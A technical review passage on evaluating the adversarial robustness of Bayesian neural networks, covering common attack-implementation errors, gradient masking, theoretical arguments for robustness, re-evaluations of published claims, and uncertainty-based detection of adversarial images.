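Two models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ in robustness only at intermediate perturbation sizes, because they are equally accurate with no perturbation and both fail completely when the perturbation is large enough. The size of the difference depends on the ε that the evaluator chooses.

In an invented example, models A and B both classify every unaltered image correctly. Their accuracy falls linearly as ε grows, reaching zero at 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B.

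| ε | Model A | Model B | Gain of B over A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80% | 83.3% | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 58.3% | 8.3 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7 |
| 0.11 | 0% | 8.3% | 8.3 |
| 0.12 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A paper on model B could truthfully report a gain of 3 points, 17 points or nothing, depending on the ε it chose. The full curves show that, for any given accuracy, B withstands a perturbation 20% larger than A does. The median perturbation needed to fool each model, 0.05 for A and 0.06 for B, would also show this. Carlini and colleagues ask for a plot of attack success against ε that continues until the attack succeeds on every image.

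Testing at the customary ε can hide a small benefit from BNNs, because ordinary networks already have near-zero robust accuracy there and a slightly better model will too. Researchers who test at only one unusual, smaller ε can exaggerate the benefit if they happen to choose the value where the gap is widest. Feng and colleagues also tested a range of smaller values and found no significant difference between BNNs and ordinary networks.

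A curve can still mislead if the attack is weaker against one of the models. Suppose A and B are equally robust, but a small programming error makes the attack on B use only five-sixths of its budget. That attack then needs ε = 0.12 to do the damage that a correct attack would do at 0.10. The evaluator gets exactly the table above, and B appears more robust than A.

### Applying softmax twice

Deep-learning libraries usually provide the softmax and the cross-entropy loss as one function, which expects logits. A BNN's output is already a set of averaged probabilities. If the attacker passes these to the function, it applies a second softmax, and the loss for an input with correct class y becomes

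$$L = -\log\frac{e^{p_y}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}} = -p_y + \log\sum_j e^{p_j}$$

instead of −log p_y. With ten classes, this equals log(e + 9) − 1 ≈ 1.46 when the BNN is certain of the correct class, and log(e + 9) ≈ 2.46 when it is certain of a wrong one. The true loss runs from zero to infinity. An attacker who sees a ten-class loss that never leaves the range from 1.46 to 2.46 has probably made this mistake.

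The narrow range does little harm by itself, since FGSM and PGD under an ℓ∞ bound use only the sign of the gradient. The second softmax also changes the gradient's direction, because the log-sum term rewards the attacker for moving probability to the strongest rival class. But this change can be small. If the correct class has a probability of 0.50, one rival r has 0.45 and the other eight classes share the rest equally, the gradient is

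$$\nabla L \approx -0.94\,\nabla p_y + 0.05\,\nabla p_r .$$

A pixel moves the wrong way only if it affects the rival class's probability about 19 times as strongly as the correct class's, and in the same direction.

A gradient of exactly zero is a greater danger. The slope of the true loss with respect to the network's log-odds for the correct class has size 1 − p_y. With the second softmax it is roughly p_y(1 − p_y), which vanishes when the network is nearly certain of any class, right or wrong. This can disable a targeted attack, which tries to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class and often starts with that probability close to zero. If it is 10⁻⁵⁰, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, so the gradient is also zero and an attack that uses the gradient's sign doesn't change any pixels.

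The fix is to pass the logarithms of the averaged probabilities to the function, as AutoAttack also requires. Feng and colleagues found a second softmax in the code behind every earlier claim they examined.

### Overconfident networks

Even a single softmax can leave the attacker without a gradient. In terms of the logits z, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla z_i .$$

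When the logit of the correct class exceeds the others by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability p_y to exactly 1, and the first term of the gradient becomes zero. At a gap of about 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, which makes the whole gradient zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, at ε = 0.031. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 79.67% under Croce and Hein's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but to 40.22% under the full AutoAttack suite. Almost every component of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which cannot change an ordinary network's decisions, made PGD far more effective.

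Feng and colleagues also rescaled logits to attack BNNs, but in a BNN the rescaling can change the prediction. Suppose three networks give the correct class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001. The average is 0.53, so the BNN is right. Dividing the logits by ten changes the probabilities to 0.53, 0.53 and 0.28, with an average of 0.45, so the rescaled BNN is wrong. An attacker may use the rescaled model to search for a perturbation, but the evaluator has to test it on the original model.

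Another remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. In their tests, PGD with a targeted form of this loss was always within 12 points of the best attack in the suite, while PGD with the cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best. For a BNN, the logarithms of the averaged probabilities can replace the logits, provided that the software computes them without rounding the probabilities first.

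### Errors in handling the random weights

An attacker may draw one network at the start and use it for the whole attack. This has the same drawback as running PGD on the posterior-mean network, because further steps exploit weaknesses that the networks the defender draws may not share. Feng and colleagues found that one of the earlier claims relied on gradients from a single randomly selected network.

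Fixing the draws is still a useful diagnostic, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it for all randomised defences. If the attack fails even when the attacker and the defender use the same few networks, the evaluator should look for masked gradients.

Overconfidence further weakens an attack that averages the gradients of the networks' separate losses. Networks that are certain of the correct class contribute nothing to the average, so the perturbation moves only in directions that further mislead networks it has already fooled. The average gradient is still not zero, so an attacker who monitors only the average will miss the problem.

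One error can partly offset another in the same program, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed without correcting them one at a time. For example, a second softmax makes each network's loss almost a linear function of its probability for the correct class. The average of the separate gradients then points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the averaged probability, so the second softmax partly offsets the error of averaging the gradients.

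### Steps that are too large or too small

If the step size α is at least 2ε, a sign-based step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to or past the edge of its allowed range. The projection then sets that pixel to exactly x + ε or x − ε. PGD therefore moves between corners of the allowed box without searching its interior.

Suppose the loss for one pixel peaks at a change of +0.04, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.2. At a change of −0.1, the gradient is positive, so the pixel moves to +0.1. The gradient is negative there, so the pixel moves back to −0.1. More steps only repeat this cycle, whereas steps of 0.02 from the original value would reach the peak in two moves.

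Large steps can be useful at the start. Croce and Hein's version of PGD begins with α = 2ε to explore the allowed region. At fixed checkpoints, it halves α and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss or if the best value has stopped improving. On some models with masked gradients, a constant step of 2ε worked best. Across all the models they tested, the fixed setting that most often worked best was α = ε/4 with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next.

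Steps can also be too small. Ten steps of 0.005 from the original image cannot change a pixel by more than 0.05, so an attack with a stated ε of 0.1 would use at most half its budget. If the evaluator plots accuracy against ε but keeps the step size and number of steps fixed, the curve becomes flat beyond ε = 0.05 because the attack cannot reach any further.

### Batch normalisation left in training mode

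Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each unit's values and divide by a standard deviation. During training, these layers compute both numbers from the current batch of images. For prediction, they should use fixed averages stored during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout active during prediction, and users can make a mistake when they set this up, because in common software a single setting puts the whole network into training mode. If they use that setting, the normalisation layers also go back to computing the mean and standard deviation from the current batch.

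The prediction for one image then depends on the other images in its batch, and this can cancel an attack. Suppose a unit has values of 1, 2 and 3 on three clean images, and the attack raises them to 6, 7 and 8. With the stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of about 0.8, the next layer receives values that are about six standard deviations too high. In training mode, the normalisation layer subtracts the new mean of 7 instead, so the next layer receives the same values as before the attack. A real defender classifying a single image would not have this protection.

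Batch statistics can also reveal which images are adversarial if the evaluator puts clean and attacked images into separate batches. Feng and colleagues found that batch statistics leaked in the code behind a claim that BNNs can detect adversarial inputs.

### Signs of gradient masking

Many of these errors have the same result, known as gradient masking: the gradients become useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five signs of it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018):

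- **FGSM fools more images than PGD.** Many small steps should find at least as high a loss as one large step, so PGD has probably become stuck.
- **Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them.** A white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has, and more.
- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed.** An attacker who may change the input freely can fool any classifier.
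- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points within ε.
- **Accuracy does not fall as ε grows.** A larger allowed region contains the smaller one, and usually contains further adversarial examples.

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the test with large perturbations has a precise threshold at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. The model then cannot tell the images apart, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%. An attack at ε = 0.5 that leaves accuracy above 10% has therefore failed.

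*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) identifies a large gap between one-step and stronger attacks as another sign of gradient masking. It reports signs of masking in two published defences, adversarial interpolation and feature scattering. Croce and Hein had already lowered the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.7% to 36.45% for adversarial interpolation and from 60.6% to 36.64% for feature scattering. On both networks, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy more than PGD with the cross-entropy loss, so comparing black-box and white-box attacks would have raised suspicion.

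A gap between one-step and stronger attacks is weak evidence of gradient masking when ε is large. Feng and colleagues measured 37% accuracy under FGSM and 1% under PGD for an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.3. This network had no defence that could mask gradients. The gap arises because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

A defence can also pass all five original tests and still have an inflated score. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports these results for one adversarially trained model:

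| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step of PGD at 8/255 | 76.81% |
| 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 | 44.83% |
| 40 steps of PGD, transferred from another model | 70.13% |
| 40 steps of PGD at 16/255 | 26.59% |
| 40 steps of PGD at 32/255 | 14.66% |
| 40 steps of PGD at 64/255 | 8.12% |

Random sampling found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and an attack with a very large ε brought accuracy to zero. AutoAttack still reduced accuracy from 44.83% to 39.43%. The signs are good for detecting an attack that has failed completely, but not one that is several points too weak.

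Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that gradient-free attacks fail most often on randomised models, because noise in the output disturbs the search. If a BNN draws new weights for every query, the failure of both a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The comparison should be repeated with fixed weight draws, which remove the noise.

### Recommendations for testing a BNN

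Feng and colleagues give seven recommendations:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. For a random model, attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Make sure that the code applies the softmax only once.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers, but keep dropout and all other sources of randomness active.
4. Monitor the gradients throughout the attack, since they should never vanish to zero.
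5. Increase ε to see whether the model breaks. If it does, check for masked gradients. If it doesn't, attack an ordinary network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed draws.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger suite such as AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, for example, the attack should lower the uncertainty as well as change the label.

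The list does not cover the step size or the number of weight draws per step. Carlini and colleagues' doubling test also works for the number of draws. If an attack with 20 draws fools the network on more images than one with ten, ten were too few. For the step size, trying several larger and smaller values is better than only doubling it.

Designing the attack for the whole system is the hardest of these to make routine. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation fundamentally flawed if it doesn't try every attack that might plausibly defeat the defence, and they warn that a useless defence could pass their entire checklist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences, even though typical evaluations of such defences had already included attacks adapted to them. No single strategy would have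 broken all 13.

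## Whether averaging over the posterior gives robustness by itself

Two theoretical arguments suggest that a BNN could resist adversarial examples without an added regulariser. One is about the model's uncertainty far from its training data, and the other is about the gradient an attacker follows. Both assume idealised conditions, so their practical value depends on how closely real networks meet them.

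### Conditions that rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

1. Its predictions do not change under any transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as a slight shift of a digit.
2. Its epistemic uncertainty is above a set level everywhere except close to the training images and their transformed copies.

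The proof covers two classes and assumes that no training image has both labels and that every network in the posterior gives the correct training label a probability of 1. Suppose a prediction counts as confident if one class has a probability above 0.9. The output changes continuously with the input, so each training image has a small ball around it in which the model is still confident and correct. Outside all these balls, the second condition guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Total entropy is never smaller than epistemic uncertainty, so both class probabilities must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Every possible input therefore gets either a confident, correct prediction or an unconfident one.

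The first condition ensures that the model can classify new images. Without it, the balls might surround only the training images, and the model would be unsure about nearly everything else. Gal and Smith illustrate this with a dataset by Gilmer and colleagues, in which each point lies on one of two concentric spheres and is classified by which sphere it is on. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points still had adversarial examples on the spheres. A model unaffected by rotation would need only one training point per sphere, because rotations carry that point to all the others.

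This proof uses a narrower definition of an adversarial example than robust accuracy does, because it includes only confident mistakes. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 95% to 15%, the model chooses the wrong class, but this does not meet the proof's definition. The result is therefore more relevant to systems that reject uncertain inputs than to accuracy under attack.

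The second condition also nearly assumes the conclusion. Gal and Smith say they did not prove that a BNN meeting their definition exists. They found that Monte Carlo dropout does not meet the definition, because it can be confident about inputs far from the data where HMC is uncertain. A nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects distant inputs can also meet the conditions, so they are not specific to Bayesian models.

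Gal and Smith tested the idea with HMC on artificial digits. They generated the images from a model of the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 4, which let them calculate how probable each image was. They then ran a multi-step gradient attack with momentum, which had won a competition in 2017, and compared it with random noise of the same size. The table gives the share of images whose label changed:

| ε | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
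|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

Gal and Smith found that the attack does little more damage to the HMC network than noise does, and concluded that it fails against HMC. But the attack drew only one network for each gradient, which gives the attacker the noisiest gradient and the weaker objective. A poorly aimed attack would also do little more damage than noise. The HMC network was more sensitive to noise than the ordinary one.

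### The vanishing-gradient theorem

The other argument comes from *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, by Carbone and colleagues. It starts from the observation that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so an attacker who brightens a corner creates an input unlike any in the data. Mathematicians picture the data as lying on a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

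The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The training data are unlimited and training is complete, so every network in the posterior has zero loss everywhere on the surface.
- The network is wide enough to represent any function that the proof needs.
- The surface is smooth and has fewer dimensions than the input space.
- The prior has no preferred direction, so networks that agree on the surface are equally probable. Carbone and colleagues count both a uniform prior and a wide Gaussian as suitable.

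The argument has three steps. First, if the loss is zero everywhere on the surface, it does not change along the surface, so any gradient must be perpendicular to it. Second, every network that slopes one way off the surface has a counterpart that slopes the other way. The counterpart is the original network plus a function that is zero on the surface but reverses the slope at the point under attack. Third, both networks fit the data equally well and the prior does not favour either, so they have equal weight in the posterior and their slopes cancel. The average gradient is therefore zero and gives an attacker no direction in which to perturb the input.

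The third step has a gap. Even if each network has a counterpart, the posterior must also give the group of networks with slope v the same probability as the group with slope −v. Carbone and colleagues called their result a theorem, but in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* the same six researchers say they had only conjectured the cancellation in 2020, and they prove a version of it.

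The theorem is also more informative about the network's output than about its loss. The loss is never negative, so any point where it equals zero is a minimum, and its gradient there is zero even for a single ordinary network. The output can still have a steep slope off the surface at such a point, and averaging can remove that slope.

### A model with two weights

A linear model is enough to show the cancellation. Let the output be

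$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

and let the model predict class 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)). All the training data lie on the line x₂ = 0. On that line, the term w₂x₂ is always zero, so the data provide no information about w₂, and its posterior is the same as its prior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, w₂ = 3 and w₂ = −3 are equally likely. Suppose the data have fixed w₁ at 2, and the attacker starts from the point (0.5, 0), which belongs to class 1.

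| Input | Probability of class 1 if w₂ = 3 | Probability of class 1 if w₂ = −3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.503 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A move of 0.4 along x₂ fools the network with w₂ = −3, but it makes the other network more confident, and the averaged decision is still correct. Even a move of 2 only brings the average probability close to one half. No move along x₂ can take it below one half, because w₂ and −w₂ are equally likely.

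A move of 0.6 along x₁ does change the averaged decision. All the draws agree on w₁, so their predictions change together and averaging does not help. If the true boundary is at zero, the move has changed the real class and the model's new prediction is correct. But if the true boundary is at −0.2 and the model has misplaced it because it had too little data, the point (−0.1, 0) is an adversarial example. The theorem excludes such errors by assuming unlimited data.

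The result also depends on the prior. If the prior mean of w₂ were 1 instead of 0, the average output at (0.5, x₂) would be 1 + x₂, and changing x₂ by −1.1 would make it negative.

Ordinary training does not give this protection by default. The gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always zero, so training leaves w₂ at its random starting value. If that value is −3, the network is vulnerable. But weight decay would shrink w₂ to zero, which in this linear model removes the weakness without any averaging. Carbone and colleagues do not expect training networks on random resamples of the data to protect them, because every resample lies on the same surface.

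### The proof for infinitely wide networks

To replace the conjecture with a proof, Bortolussi and colleagues used the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors becomes a Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. After training on inputs x₁, …, x_N, the average output is a weighted sum of kernels,

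$$\bar f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,K(x, x_i),$$

where the weights a_i depend on the training data but not on x.

For a fully connected network, the kernel depends only on the inner products x·x, x·x_i and x_i·x_i. Suppose the data lie on a flat surface through the origin. Let v be a direction of length one at right angles to this surface, so that v·x = 0 and v·x_i = 0 for every point on it. If an attacker moves a distance t from x in the direction v, the kernel becomes

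$$K(x + tv,\, x_i) = g(x\cdot x + t^2,\; x\cdot x_i,\; x_i\cdot x_i),$$

where g is the function that defines the kernel. The move affects the average output only through t², whose slope at t = 0 is zero, so the average output has no slope off the surface.

This version holds for a training set of any size, because it does not require zero loss. With limited data, the slope along the surface may not be zero. The slope off the surface is zero on average, but individual networks still have slopes in that direction and may be easy to fool. As with w₂ in the linear model, the distribution of this off-surface slope stays the same as its prior after training.

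Bortolussi and colleagues checked the prediction on a small regression problem with data on the line x₁ = x₂. They trained networks with one hidden layer and, at 70 points on the line, measured the average slope at right angles to it. The noise level is the standard deviation that the BNN assumes for the training targets.

| Hidden neurons | HMC, noise level 0.4 | HMC, noise level 0.1 | Ordinary network |
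|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The HMC networks had much smaller slopes off the line than the ordinary networks. Their slopes along the line were between 1.2 and 1.3, up to 90 times as steep as those off it. Ordinary networks also improved with width, which Bortolussi and colleagues take as a sign that the limit may partly benefit them too. The experiment supports the theorem, but under conditions very close to its assumptions.

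### From a zero gradient to robustness

A zero gradient at x does not prove that the model is robust near x. In the formula above, the average output can still change with t², so a larger move off the surface may flip the decision. This would be gradient masking. PGD often starts from a random point within ε of x, which is already off the surface, so the theorem does not apply there.

Images are also unlikely to lie on a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on a curved one, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a smooth surface is almost flat over short distances. They do not prove this or estimate the error. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the limit in their theorem is never reached in practice, and that they could not rigorously determine how close a given network is to it.

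Infinite width alone is not enough for robustness. Grosse and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that a Gaussian process classifier was vulnerable to attack. This does not contradict the theorem, because their data did not have to meet its other conditions, but it suggests that those conditions matter in practice.

### The original image experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested BNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with HMC and variational inference. They first averaged the gradient over increasing numbers of posterior draws. The average shrank towards zero and levelled off at about 100 draws, while the gradients of single networks stayed large. They took this as evidence that the networks approximately met the theorem's conditions.

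A small gradient is weak evidence of robustness, however, because sign-based attacks such as FGSM ignore its size. Carbone and colleagues made this point themselves, and therefore also ran attacks. They used ε = 0.1, 500 images and 250 posterior draws, with 15 steps for PGD. For comparison, they also changed each pixel by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The robust accuracies were:

| Dataset and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
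|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four cases, random changes did more damage than PGD. Carbone and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients. The result also proves that the networks had adversarial examples that PGD missed. On Fashion-MNIST with variational inference, random signs fooled the network on at least 17% more of the images than PGD did, so the 91.6% accuracy under PGD must have been well above the accuracy under the worst attack.

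They also trained more than 1,000 networks with different settings and compared accuracy with robustness to FGSM. Among the HMC networks, the more accurate ones were also more robust, but the most accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. Networks trained with variational inference behaved more like the ordinary ones. The comparison used a one-step attack and a different ε for each training method, so it cannot show which method is most robust.

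### The re-evaluation

Feng and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments after correcting the averaged gradients, the double softmax and the numerical overflow in the original code. Their PGD attack used 40 steps.

| Inference method | Attack | Reported in 2020 | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
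| Variational | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

On unaltered images, the re-evaluated networks were 95.89% accurate with HMC and 97.35% accurate with variational inference, so the attack caused nearly all of the errors.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The original attacks used ε = 0.1. Feng and colleagues do not state ε next to their results, but their appendix describes breaking these networks at 0.3. The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% probably reflects both a correct attack and a perturbation three times as large. This result shows that the networks are not robust at the usual perturbation size for MNIST, but not how robust they are at 0.1.

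Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments. They describe the theoretical analysis as correct and do not contest it in the infinite limit, but they object that it does not seem to explain what happens in real networks.

Bortolussi and colleagues published new measurements in a revised preprint before this critique appeared, so they were not responding to it. They used networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, 50 posterior draws, and perturbation sizes of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. The last column shows the share of images on which PGD failed.

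| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% |
| MNIST | Variational | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| MNIST | HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 82.8% | 63.9% |

At the same ε, the MNIST figure for variational inference is 43 points below the one from 2020, though the network and its training also differ. HMC still has a large advantage over an ordinary network, at 53 points on MNIST. But the attack again averages the gradients of separate losses. This error exaggerates the advantage of BNNs because it weakens only the attacks on them, as a single ordinary network has nothing to average. FGSM and an attack by Carlini and Wagner gave similar results for HMC, but they used the same averaged gradients, so their agreement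 adds little evidence. The HMC network also misclassified more than five times as many unaltered MNIST images as the ordinary one, which makes it hard to tell robustness from a poorer fit.

The abstract of the 2025 journal version keeps the claim that BNNs can be both accurate and robust to gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, and does not mention the critique.

### A benchmark without added regularisers

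Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs, using all four inference methods, and compared them with ordinary networks. On MNIST and FashionMNIST they used a four-layer convolutional network (CNN), and on CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers. The robust accuracies under PGD were:

| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
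| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

Every figure is below the 10% expected from random guessing. On unaltered images, all the networks were about equally accurate, at around 99% on MNIST, 92–93% on FashionMNIST and 93–95% on CIFAR-10. The ordinary CNN did slightly better than the BNNs under attack, but differences this small are weak evidence of which method is more robust when the attack breaks every network.

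Testing with FGSM alone would have led to a different conclusion. On CIFAR-10, function-space inference had a robust accuracy of 43.85% under FGSM, compared with 23.95% for the ordinary network, but under PGD this 20-point advantage shrank to less than half a point. On MNIST, the mean-field CNN had a robust accuracy of 2.60% under FGSM, compared with 37.18% for the ordinary CNN, which would have suggested that Bayesian inference makes a network much less robust.

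In tests at smaller values of ε, Feng and colleagues varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training, and plotted the highest and lowest robust accuracy for each method. The results depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, but BNNs had no marked advantage.

Bortolussi and colleagues compared the methods using one choice of settings for each, at a fairly small ε, so part of the gap between an HMC network and an ordinary one could come from those settings. A fair test would run the same correctly computed attack on the best networks of each kind, or on the full range of each.

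### Other comparisons

Feng and colleagues summarise several other comparisons of BNNs with ordinary networks from 2021. In his Oxford thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness. Feng and colleagues credit him with the first negative evidence on BNNs, so doubts about HMC predate their own re-evaluation.

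Two studies of larger networks reported more favourable results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang and colleagues trained Bayesian versions of VGG, a deep convolutional network for images, with Bayes by Backprop and with Flipout, which gives each image in a batch its own random weight changes. They reported that these networks were surprisingly robust. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Uchendu and colleagues applied variational inference to VGG and DenseNet, another deep image network, and reported only marginal improvements over ordinary versions.

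Neither team released its code, so Feng and colleagues could not check for the errors they had found elsewhere. They broke Bayes by Backprop in their own benchmark, but on different architectures. The claims about VGG and DenseNet therefore remain unconfirmed, and the claim by Uchendu and colleagues would be modest even if correct.

### How close the HMC networks are to the exact posterior

The theorem is about the exact posterior, so HMC is the most relevant test. Feng and colleagues could run it only on a CNN with about 100,000 parameters, and they regard the robustness of larger HMC networks as an open question. To save memory, they used 10,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. They discarded the first 100 draws and kept the next 100.

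They report about 96% test accuracy with this setup, but their benchmark lists 99.26% for HMC on MNIST. They do not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether the benchmark used the same setup.

The sampler also moved only a short way between draws. Each iteration had 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001. With the standard unit-variance momentum, this moves a typical weight by only about 0.02, ignoring the effect of the potential energy. A chain of 200 iterations may therefore stay near its starting point and miss most of the posterior. Feng and colleagues do not report whether separate runs agreed.

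The runs that favoured BNNs have a similar weakness. Carbone and colleagues measured vanishing gradients on MNIST using an HMC network sampled with ten steps of 0.002, which gives the same short trajectory. Bortolussi and colleagues later used 20 steps of 0.025, a trajectory 25 times as long, but attacked the resulting network only with averaged gradients. A stronger test would run several long chains on a small network, check that they agree, and attack the loss of the averaged prediction over a range of ε.

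## Using uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs

A BNN that misclassifies attacked images could still be safe to use if its uncertainty were high on them, because the system could then reject them. The usual detector rejects an input if the uncertainty of its prediction exceeds a threshold τ. Some researchers measure uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, and others use only its epistemic part, the mutual information between the label and the weights. A lower τ rejects more attacked images but also more genuine ones.

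### Scoring a detector

Early papers reported the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the threshold τ, but it does not measure whether the classifier's predictions are correct.

Feng and colleagues use average selective accuracy instead. They reject the most uncertain 0%, 1% and so on up to 99% of the test set, calculate the accuracy on the remaining images each time, and average the 100 values. Half of their test images are clean and half attacked. If the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, a perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% by the time it has rejected half the set. The worst detector rejects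 the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero, and with a random detector it stays at 50%. Feng and colleagues give reference values of 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for the worst.

The first and last of these values are slightly wrong because they are based on the assumption that accuracy changes linearly. When a perfect detector has rejected a share r of the images, up to one half, the accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r). At r = 0.25 this is 66.7%, compared with 75% on a straight line. The limits are therefore about 84.4% and 15.6%, and a score of 17% or 18% is almost as bad as possible.

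### Dropout variance and the first adapted attack

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and used the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty. They added a density score, which measures how close the image's last-hidden-layer values are to those of training images from the predicted class. They combined the two scores with a logistic regression, using the same attacks to generate its training and test examples. The AUC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on photographs of house numbers.

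Their own results showed how an attacker could defeat the variance score. They ran two versions of iterative FGSM, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that kept going. On CIFAR-10, stopping early raised the uncertainty of 83.4% of the images, but continuing raised it for only 4.0%. This is because the dropout networks' predictions vary near the boundary between two classes but converge on the wrong class further across it. The combined detector still had an AUC of 0.954 against the longer attack, because the density score fell for 98.8% of the images.

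*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested this detector and nine others. Using the dropout variance over 30 passes per image, the detector caught 96% of MNIST images altered by two simple attacks and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of genuine images. Against Carlini and Wagner's own stronger attack, which was not yet designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% of altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

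They then adapted the attack. Their first attempt merged the classifier and the uncertainty score into one objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the results. The score is built from probabilities, whose scale varies too much for the optimiser to balance them against the other terms. Their second attempt drew K dropout networks and added up a separate loss for each:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

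Here Z_j(x′)_i is the logit of network j for class i, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and κ is a margin. Once network j's logit for t exceeds its other logits by κ, its term stops changing and the attack works only on the remaining networks, which avoids the usual drawback of summing separate losses. The objective contains no uncertainty term, but minimising it still lowers the variance because the networks all predict t with high confidence. This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

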